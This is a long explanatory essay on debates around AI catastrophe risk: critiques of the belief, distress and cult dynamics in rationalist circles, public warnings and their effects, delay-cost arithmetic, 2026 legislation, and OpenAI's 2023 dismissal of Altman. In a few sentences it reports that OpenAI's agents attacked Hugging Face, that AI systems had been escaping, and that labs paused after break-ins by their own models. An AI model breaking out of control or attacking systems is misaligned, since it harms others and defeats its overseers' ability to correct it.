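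Cegłowski's outside argument begins with the question, "What kind of person does sincerely believing this stuff turn you into?" He thinks the belief makes people grandiose. He argues that someone who multiplies tiny probabilities by trillions of future lives will decide that no other work matters and will neglect poor people nearby, and that rich men in the technology industry come to think they are Batman. He worries most about what he calls "AI cosplay", in which people who fear a manipulative machine start to behave like one. He had seen rationalists call people they considered ineffective "non-player characters", the term for video game characters controlled by the computer.

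MIRI agreed that treating people as pawns is dangerous, but doubted that people who worry about AI do it more than other programmers. It also argued that this sort of criticism works just as well against true beliefs. If a clown says that 2 + 2 = 5, one can point out that he is a clown, but he would still be a clown if he had said 4. Many people before the Wright brothers had wrongly thought they could fly, but anyone who concluded from this that the Wrights would fail too would have been wrong.

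According to MIRI, a listener who has heard good arguments no longer needs to give much weight to first impressions. That is right if the listener can tell good arguments from bad ones, but Cegłowski doubts that he himself can. In his twenties he listened to conspiracy theorists on late-night radio and sometimes pulled his car over, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. Someone who finds every strange argument convincing learns little from being convinced by another, and does better to ask whether independent experts agree.

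Cegłowski's own opening example shows the limits of the outside view. In 1945, physicists checked whether the first atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Their worry would have sounded absurd to most people, and only a calculation could show that it was groundless. Cegłowski argues that the physicists could trust the calculation because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, and that nobody understands minds that well. He compared AI risk to string theory because no experiment could test claims about AI risk with the technology of 2016. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) quoted the comparison ten years later, when researchers were running such experiments.

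### Accounts of distress

The fullest first-hand account of harm is Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). Taylor turned down a job at Google to work as a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, and also spent time around the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clear thinking. In October 2017 she had a psychotic breakdown in which she believed that she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and was severely depressed for months after. She knew of at least three other people in the immediate social circle who had gone into psychiatric institutions.

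Taylor thinks her work shaped her delusions. MIRI's leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner, and the organisation became so secretive that researchers were not supposed to ask one another what they were working on. People discouraged her from writing a blog post about when such AI might arrive, saying that discussing this could make it arrive sooner. She suggests it is hardly surprising that, after more than a year of hearing that a blog post might help destroy the world, she came to believe her thoughts could destroy it.

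Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that she had left out a more important influence. He wrote that most of the people who broke down were connected to Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI who considered ordinary institutions corrupt, or to the group known as the Zizians. He thought a mixture of paranoia and psychedelic drugs had made them ill. Vassar denied this. After talking to him, Alexander added that they agreed there had been a cluster of related cases around 2017, but he still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly contributed through his ideas.

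In *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor answered that she had taken psychedelics before she talked much with Vassar. She said at least two other former MIRI employees who had little contact with him or the Zizians had also become psychotic. She added that part of her job had been to think seriously about how a future AI might torture vast numbers of people.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute. Taylor was losing sleep, taking drugs and spending most of her time in one small community, and a single case can't show which of these mattered most. Her account is good evidence of what her delusions were about, but weaker evidence of what caused them. She doesn't regret choosing MIRI, and sees no reason to think Google or a university would have been better for her.

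Four hospital admissions also don't show that breakdowns were unusually common. A 2019 review by Hannah Jongsma and colleagues found that about 27 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, one would expect 0.08 cases over three years in a circle of 100 people (100 × 3 × 0.00027), so four would be alarming, but one would expect about four in a circle of 5,000. Taylor's description suggests a circle much closer to 100 people, but the circle had no clear boundary. A fair comparison would also need figures for people of the same age in other demanding work, such as start-ups or graduate school.

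### Why some small groups became abusive

To write *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan, a member of the rationalist community, interviewed ten people connected with its troubled offshoots. Perhaps half a dozen small groups developed very strange beliefs, and a few harmed their members badly. Leverage Research tried to build a complete theory of psychology, and some of its staff ended up fighting one another with occult rituals. Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, took some of its ideas from a role-playing game, and its leader gained great power over the members.

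Brennan traces part of the problem to Yudkowsky's early essays, known as the Sequences. In them, Yudkowsky seems to promise that readers can learn to think well enough to solve their own problems and help decide humanity's future. This appeals especially to people whose lives are going badly, who are also the least able to leave if a group mistreats them. Rationalists tend to distrust conventional experts, and some look for an unconventional one to follow. Rationalists also admire people who take an idea to its conclusion and act on it, even if that means breaking rules, so a mistaken theory can do far more damage than it would if people only discussed it.

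Fear of AI can make this worse. If extinction is near, ordinary jobs seem pointless, but many people don't have the skills to work on AI safety. Some of them join any project that might help, or spend months trying to fix their own minds so that they can be useful. Consequentialist reasoning makes them easier to exploit. The leader of Black Lotus convinced some people that he was a genius held back by depression, and that whatever they sacrificed to help him would be small compared with what he could do for the world.

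The same belief helped some people. Mike Blume was depressed and unemployed when he joined Benton House, an early rationalist group house. He got himself out of bed by thinking that the future of the universe depended on it, and he learned to program. He now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health. Even at Leverage, the teams with practical goals, such as one that developed a cryptocurrency, did better than those that spent ten hours at a time examining each other's minds.

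These comparisons suggest that people's daily activities, and whether they still see anyone outside the group, matter more than how high they think the stakes are. However, Brennan picked most of the groups because they had gone wrong, so the interviews can suggest causes but can't show how often the belief leads to abuse. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, and that their dysfunction is just more interesting. Brennan also knew many of the people involved, which made them more willing to talk but may have softened the verdict.

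### How the field forms its views

A community can reason badly without making anybody ill. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined the field's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They imagine a student who joins a club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and takes a job building language models because of what she learned there. In her spare time she reads safety research on the community's own forums. She could do all this without having to answer a serious critic.

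In the podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed describes a community that sustains itself by reproducing its own sense of urgency, much of it based on American fear of China. This may explain why members feel hurried, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to hurry. Medical students also join societies, read the standard textbooks and take career advice from doctors, and this doesn't make medicine worse. The important thing is whether people in a field listen to good objections.

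The evidence on whether people in AI safety think alike is mixed. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, found more disagreement than expected with the field's standard views, including the view that the main threat is an AI with the wrong aims taking over. That sample is too small to represent the field, but the experts in it don't seem to all share the same views. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* is more critical. It argues that researchers who worry about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths, such as review by people who don't share the author's assumptions.

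### Religion and TESCREAL

Cegłowski calls the fear of AI "Religion 2.0". He says believers imagine an all-powerful being that will either save or destroy everyone, insist that people must act now, and need money. He lists four ways superintelligence is supposed to offer immortality, including the digital resurrection of the dead.

The comparison to religion fits some AI enthusiasts well. It fits less well with someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, since prophets don't usually say they are probably wrong. Many people who fear advanced AI also expect no paradise and would rather nobody built it. MIRI points out that religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, and that telling them apart requires looking at the arguments and the results.

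The comparison is more useful as a warning about how people respond to criticism. A commenter on Taylor's post described starting to feel bad while arguing with a committed effective altruist, because the objections called the man's entire life into question. Someone whose job, friends and sense of purpose all depend on taking a danger seriously will find it hard to conclude that the danger is small.

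In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a historical version of the criticism. They trace seven movements to twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They call these movements TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four hope technology will radically transform humanity, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that a shared dream of utopia motivates both the people racing to build human-level AI and many of those who warn about it.

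The paper appeared in a special issue of *First Monday*. According to Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science can publish. That might explain why some ideas receive more attention than they deserve.

Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, object that the acronym lumps together people who disagree deeply, and that it ignores the left-wing tradition in transhumanism. Many effective altruists, for instance, mainly want to fight malaria. Hinton and Bengio belong to none of these movements.

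Even if the history is right, it can't show that AI is safe. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistical idea of correlation, were eugenicists, but correlation is still a sound idea.

Gebru and Torres also argue, without relying on history, that engineers can test a system built for a defined task but can't establish that a system meant to do everything is safe, so nobody should try to build one. Many people who fear extinction would agree. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) look for this kind of common ground between AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers, who concentrate on present harm. They distinguish this approach from confronting the other side, ignoring it or merely coexisting with it.

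### What harm to believers can show

Suppose a hospital tells two patients they have a fatal cancer, but one of them is healthy and was diagnosed from somebody else's scan. Both lie awake, neglect their work and quarrel with their families. Nobody could tell from their distress which of them was ill. In the same way, people who expect AI to kill everyone will probably suffer whether or not they are right, so their suffering is almost no evidence about the danger of AI.

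Signs that a group reasons badly are more informative, because they affect how much weight its opinion deserves. Imagine an outsider who puts the risk at 2%, then raises it to 10% when she learns that a hundred researchers are worried. If she discovers that 99 of them copied the hundredth, she should lower her estimate most of the way back to 2%. She has no reason to go below 2%, because people who copy a belief without checking it haven't found any evidence against it. Taylor's and Brennan's accounts are therefore a reason to give less weight to agreement within a few Berkeley households, but little reason to discount the much broader AI Impacts surveys.

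Harm to believers can also be a reason to act differently on the same belief. Suppose a safety researcher can work 60 hours a week for two years and then burn out, or 35 hours a week for as long as her work is useful. At 50 weeks a year, the first plan gives 6,000 hours. The second gives 5,250 hours if AI makes her work irrelevant in three years, and 35,000 if that takes 20 years. If those are the only two possibilities, the first plan produces more work on average only if she is more than about 97% sure of the three-year one.

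The calculation treats every hour as equally valuable, and she might reasonably think that early work counts for more. But few people can justify 97% confidence about when advanced AI will arrive. Certainty that there are only a few years left can harm a believer more than a high p(doom) does, because it makes rest, savings and friendships seem pointless.

### Habits people in the field recommend

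Brennan advises people to keep friends outside the movement, to separate their work from their housing and therapy, and to choose projects where they can tell whether they are succeeding. Long, tense conversations about the group's own feelings are a warning sign. If a friend joins a group that seems to be going wrong, Brennan suggests staying in touch and talking about ordinary things, since people who constantly have to defend their group tend to stop seeing outsiders. Brennan also says established members should be honest with newcomers about how few of them will find jobs in AI safety, and shouldn't treat the lives of those who don't as pointless.

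Taylor recommends checking a supposedly great thinker's ideas against other sources to see how much is new. MIRI suggests that people who disagree each look for a claim that would change their mind if it were false. Both habits make a group less likely to mistake loyalty for evidence.

Brennan also advises people to trust a chain of reasoning less the longer and more abstract it is, especially if it concludes that nothing else matters or that hurting someone is acceptable. Strictly applied, this advice counts against the argument for AI catastrophe, which is long and abstract and makes most other concerns look trivial. A believer can still follow the advice by requiring a stronger argument for actions that would harm other people if she were wrong. She might let an argument she thinks has a 10% chance of being right persuade her to change careers, but not to deceive or injure anyone. Brennan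 suggests that rationalists should talk more about "ethical injunctions", things a person shouldn't do even with a really good argument for doing them, such as murder.

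## Have public warnings about AI catastrophe done good or harm?

People who fear advanced AI also try to persuade others. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Bengio and Elon Musk, but no laboratory paused. Critics say such warnings distract from present harms, help AI companies, delay cures and predict disasters that never arrive. Some also say they have incited violence.

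### Attention to present harms

In June 2023 the editors of the journal Nature told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editors, quotes their verdict that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about other dangers. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American, and registered their hypotheses in advance. One group read five news headlines about AI as an existential threat, each with a few opening lines. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do,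 how likely it was to do it, or how much it would matter.

In two of the experiments, the existential headlines strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, false information and lost jobs, which people still thought were more likely than catastrophe.

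In the second experiment, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

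These experiments can't show whether warnings have left other causes with less money or fewer laws. People rating dangers can give every one nine out of ten, but a foundation can't spend the same million dollars on both preventing extinction and investigating biased hiring software. A legislature also has a limited number of days in session.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find the claim that warnings about AI catastrophe distract from present harms largely unsupported. They look at what politicians did. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models but signed several about deepfakes and other current problems. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. For instance,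 removing biased material from training data may help with present harms but do nothing about extinction.

Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he isn't a neutral judge of its critics. The examples also can't show how many laws about present harms politicians would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. But present harms still get political attention. In November 2026 American voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists data centres, workers' welfare and civil rights among the new majority's priorities, alongside the safety of frontier models.

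Swoboda and colleagues also consider a milder objection, that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, foolish or malicious. On this view, governments could guard against those failings, as they should anyway, and spend little on scenarios about superintelligent machines. Swoboda and colleagues reply that somebody may have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which human failings would matter most in them.

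Some campaigners have the opposite worry, that talk of extinction doesn't hold people's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such talk had produced no lasting public movement. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs, relationships and mental health were better at raising concern. They work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, and they wrote before the alarm of September 2026. Still, their results make it harder to believe that extinction was crowding out everything else.

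### Whether the companies benefit

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, told The Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had already made a similar argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), though in his version most of the people giving warnings could be sincere. He borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's idea of Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists supported a ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited from it. Andreessen compares sincere believers in AI risk to the Baptists, and executives who would gain from rules that keep out start-ups to the bootleggers. Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* also accepts that the believers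 may be sincere but says that people with other aims are exploiting them.

It's hard to tell whether warnings attract investors. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, the year the pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk were published. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because its success both attracted investors and alarmed researchers. They also point out that tobacco and energy companies have usually played down the dangers of their products. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the danger of cigarettes doesn't make them more appealing, while a machine powerful enough to escape control might also be powerful enough to make its owners rich.

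The claim about regulation is easier to check, because companies have had to take positions on actual proposals. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models, as a company seeking protection from competitors would. But OpenAI opposed the California bill that Newsom vetoed the following year, even though it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and so spared most start-ups. The bill would not have helped OpenAI burden small rivals, and OpenAI's opposition suggests that it disliked strict rules for itself.

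Later proposals would be stricter still on the leading companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that members of Congress had proposed by December 2026. All three would let the government block dangerous models. One would require approval before the release of any advanced model. Another, the draft SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to other people. None of the three would override stronger state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would have overridden such laws, sparing companies from having to follow different rules in each state.

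A licence could still protect the leaders later. If approval cost $20 million, a company with billions in revenue could easily afford it, but a start-up about to catch up might not be able to. Open-weights developers, who publish their trained models for anyone to run, also have reason to worry, because they can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. In the summer of 2026 a group published a letter defending open weights. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign it, but said three days later that it had "never advocated for a ban" on such models. Amodei did call for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. A crackdown would help Anthropic commercially, whether or not it made anyone safer.

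A company can profit from a good rule as well as a bad one. When inspectors ground a careless airline, its safer competitors gain, and so do passengers. The critics therefore need to examine a particular rule and show that it keeps out rivals without reducing the danger.

### How many lives a delay would cost

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen also argues that slowing AI will kill people, and that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. "Murder" is too strong. Regulators who insist on years of drug trials also let some patients die, and most people accept this because untested drugs can kill too. But anyone who wants to slow AI should be able to say why the delay is worth those deaths.

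About 60 million people die every year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a share *s* of these deaths once it arrived. A year's delay would then result in 60 million × *s* more deaths. If the delay lowered the risk of extinction by *d*, it would save 8 billion × *d* lives in expectation. The lives lost and the lives saved are equal when *d* = 0.0075 × *s*.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost in a year's delay | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
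|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600,000 | 0.0075 percentage points |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.075 percentage points |
| 100% | 60 million | 0.75 percentage points |

Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% and expects AI to prevent a tenth of deaths should accept the delay if it lowers the risk to 4.925% or less. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% should reject it, because even removing the whole risk would save only 800,000 lives in expectation, while the delay would lose 6 million. The last row is for someone who expects AI to prevent every death. Its figures stay the same if AI would also give people centuries of extra life, because extinction would take those centuries from all 8 billion people.

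The calculation favours a short delay much more than a long one. If AI would prevent every death, a person who puts the risk at 5% could justify fewer than seven years of delay, even if the delay eliminated the risk (0.05 × 8 billion people / 60 million deaths a year ≈ 6.7 years). By this calculation, the permanent ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed would not be justified unless AI's medical benefits were much smaller, the risk were much higher or future generations counted too. Bostrom counted them in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and argued that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Thorstad's model, in which the same danger returns every century, gives a far smaller figure.

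A delay might also leave the risk unchanged or increase it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a year's delay lowers the risk by half a percentage point, because researchers use the time well, and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount, because a less careful developer takes the lead. The expected reduction is 0.1 percentage points, or 8 million lives, which is just enough to justify the delay if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths. If the chances are 55% and 45% instead, the expected gain is 4 million lives, which is too few to justify it.

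China is the rival people usually have in mind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. If American companies waited an extra six months before releasing new models, Chinese laboratories would also have to wait longer to learn from those models. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. These estimates are rough, but they weaken the common assumption that China would keep the same pace if the United States slowed down.

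Andreessen also assumes that slowing the most advanced AI would delay its medical benefits. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, replies that scientists have barely begun to use the models they already have, and could keep using them during a pause. If most of the early cures would come from existing models, the first row of the table is more accurate than the last.

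So far, warnings have probably caused few deaths by delaying cures, because they have hardly slowed AI down. Critics who say the warnings attracted billions in investment should be wary of also saying they delayed cures, since more investment would usually bring cures sooner.

### Were the warnings false alarms?

The 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause, and those six months passed without a catastrophe. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and several stronger models after that, and humanity has survived. To a critic, the letter's warning looks like a failed prediction.

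The letter's signatories wanted time for laboratories and outside experts to agree on safety rules, and they also raised concerns about propaganda and job losses. They had not predicted a catastrophe within six months, so it is fairer to judge the letter by whether a pause in 2023 would have been useful. Altman said that April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, so a pause might have changed little there. Safety researchers would also have spent the pause studying much weaker systems than the ones that worry them now. The letter may have come too early to do much good, but that is a lesser fault than raising a false alarm.

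El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, makes the charge against two later works, *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He reads both as claiming that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within ten years. This overstates them, because the book's prediction is conditional and *AI 2027* has an alternative ending in which people keep control. El Louadi also wrote eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

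Other sceptics think people can wait because they will have plenty of chances to step in. Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer is "don't build one", and Eric Schmidt once asked whether humans wouldn't notice the danger and turn the machines off. Swoboda and colleagues agree that people have such choices before anyone builds a superintelligence, but doubt that they would afterwards, since a superintelligence could make money and manipulate people. They also point out that a pause is one of those choices. To pause in time, people would need somebody to tell them when to stop.

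Three years of warnings about AI catastrophe have not made the American public complacent. It is still reasonable to fear that too many warnings could lead people to ignore one about a real danger. The senior Democrat who said that Coxon was damaging his own credibility had this in mind.

### Public opinion

Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. The pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk appeared during that period, but millions of people were also trying ChatGPT for the first time. Public unease also predated the warnings. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* notes that surveys consistently found more concern than excitement, though many people felt both equally.

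By September 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said it was developing too fast. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that in the same poll, around eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that few people wanted to stop AI completely, and that most expected it to bring medical breakthroughs and thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

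Hoes and Gilardi's experiments show that warnings can make people more worried about catastrophe, at least for a few minutes. They can't show how much of the change since 2022 came from warnings, and other causes are easy to find. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the pollsters' reporters that he was most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks. When he talked about robots killing everybody, he mentioned the film *Terminator*, which is much older than either letter.

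### The 2026 letter

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked for less than the 2023 signatories did. They wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research in case that became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that they turned to the government because each company thinks it would lose too much by slowing down alone.

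That modest request helped the letter win unusual support. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Both companies' chief scientists signed it, as did Amodei. An early count found signatures from about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Soares complained that the wording was too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapsing, officials would close it at once, and nobody would begin by praising the better commutes it could bring.

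The two letters are hard to compare as tests of what warnings achieve, because by 2026 AI was far more capable and OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face only days before the employees published their letter. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz says that many people became much more alarmed as details of the attack came out. The employees' letter gave them something specific to ask for.

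### Law

After the 2023 letter, Britain held an international summit on AI safety and Biden issued his executive order. Both also followed ChatGPT's success and the Statement on AI Risk, so the letter was at most one of several causes. Trump rescinded the order soon after returning to office. Senator John Hickenlooper said in November 2026 that "there's a perception that we haven't done anything", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

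The 2026 letter has left a clearer trace in proposed laws. Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the first bill to deal directly with "pacing". It would let a government testing body limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of the company's research, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. This is close to what the employees wanted to make possible. But Amodei had published an essay in September calling for the same thing, and bipartisan talks in the Senate still stalled later that month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The bill became more plausible after the Democrats won both chambers in November. An exit poll found that AI and data centres mattered a lot to more than half of voters, but it did not separate those worried about extinction from those worried about higher electricity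 bills.

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December, and the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus about what a final law should contain. Trump could veto any bill that passed, and overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Based on the majorities in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), that would require the votes of every Democrat, 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

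In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says he thinks the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress. Although Wiblin advocates slowing down AI, he gives the attack as much credit as Coxon's warning. Coxon himself said people listened to him because AI systems had been escaping.

### Company conduct

Neither letter is known to have made a company slow down. The laboratories' training pauses in 2026 followed break-ins by their own models. Rodriguez points out that since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. A company with that policy can endorse a call for everyone to slow down while refusing to do so before its competitors.

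Companies have offered some smaller measures. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that included outside safety audits, and the White House later gave developers until 31 December to hire the auditors. In November OpenAI published figures on how quickly its models were getting better at predicting text. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, it asked other companies to do the same and suggested using the figures to measure the pace of progress. Such a measure is one of the tools the employees had asked for, but it doesn't oblige anyone to slow AI development.

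## Was the OpenAI board right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023?

OpenAI's directors had more power over an AI company than the people who signed open letters, who could only ask companies to behave differently. In November 2023, the directors dismissed Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving. Many commentators blamed the episode on the directors' fear of AI, but the directors say they dismissed Altman because they could no longer believe what he told them.

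### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm to raise money from investors. Microsoft put in $13 billion, and by late 2023 the business was worth tens of billions. The non-profit's board still governed everything OpenAI did, and its independent directors held no shares.

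Directors of an ordinary company answer to shareholders, who rarely forgive them for driving out a successful chief executive, but a non-profit has no owners. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury in Elon Musk's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI that a non-profit's directors owe their loyalty to its mission and may dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing it (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but on this point he was describing ordinary practice at charities.

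In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ran the company together, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University think tank. Dismissing Altman required a majority of four, so the three independent directors needed Sutskever's vote.

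### The five days

On Thursday 16 November, those four signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. OpenAI (2023) announced the decision the next day. It said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors in doing their job, but gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman. They expected him to stay on as president, but he resigned within hours.

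Over the weekend, Altman's supporters negotiated for his return. On Sunday the directors said in another statement that his behaviour and "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. That night they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes 78 text messages that Murati and Altman exchanged over 14 hours. At about 2:30 on Monday morning he asked her whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

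Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and everyone else at OpenAI. More than 750 employees, over 95% of the staff, then signed a letter threatening to accept. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed because he had come to fear that the company would collapse. The remaining directors also met Anthropic to discuss a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge, as Sutskever confirmed in testimony covered by Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He said he was "not excited" about the idea.

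On 21 November the directors agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. In a message to staff that OpenAI published the following week, Altman said the company hadn't lost a single employee or customer.

### Blaming effective altruism

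Commentators were blaming effective altruism before the crisis was over. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) said the movement's followers seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms", and reported that three of the six directors had deep ties to it. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, Dustin Moskovitz's grant-making organisation. McCauley sat on the board of one of the movement's main charities, and D'Angelo on the board of Moskovitz's software company.

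The Daily Beast's opinion piece *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* claimed that a "tiny group of doomsayers" had hijacked the company to expel a heretic who was developing AI too fast. As evidence, it cited the choice of Shear, who had said he wanted to cut the pace of AI development from ten to two, and an OpenAI executive's assurance that the dismissal was not a response to malfeasance. But that assurance didn't rule out the board's stated reason, because a chief executive can mislead his directors without stealing or breaking the law.

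The directors took AI risk seriously, but that doesn't explain why they dismissed Altman when they did. McCauley had worked with him on the board since 2018. D'Angelo, one of the three directors Semafor linked to effective altruism, stayed on the board that took Altman back. Altman had signed the Statement on AI Risk in May 2023, so he too had treated the danger as real. The difference by November was that two senior colleagues, Sutskever and Murati, had complained about him.

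Investors had paid the board little attention before the dismissal. Only days earlier, Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early investor in OpenAI, told a conference that people "get hung up on structure" and asked "who freaking cares" about it if the aim was to change the world.

### The reasons the directors gave

Toner told The Wall Street Journal that the dismissal was about lost trust, not AI safety. The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"* quotes her as saying the directors wanted to make the organisation better able to achieve its mission.

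Toner gave examples in a 2024 podcast interview. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given them false information about the company's formal safety processes. Toner had co-written a paper that praised Anthropic for delaying the release of its chatbot and criticised the hype around ChatGPT. She said Altman then lied to other directors to try to force her off the board. In her view, he could explain away any one of these incidents but not all of them together.

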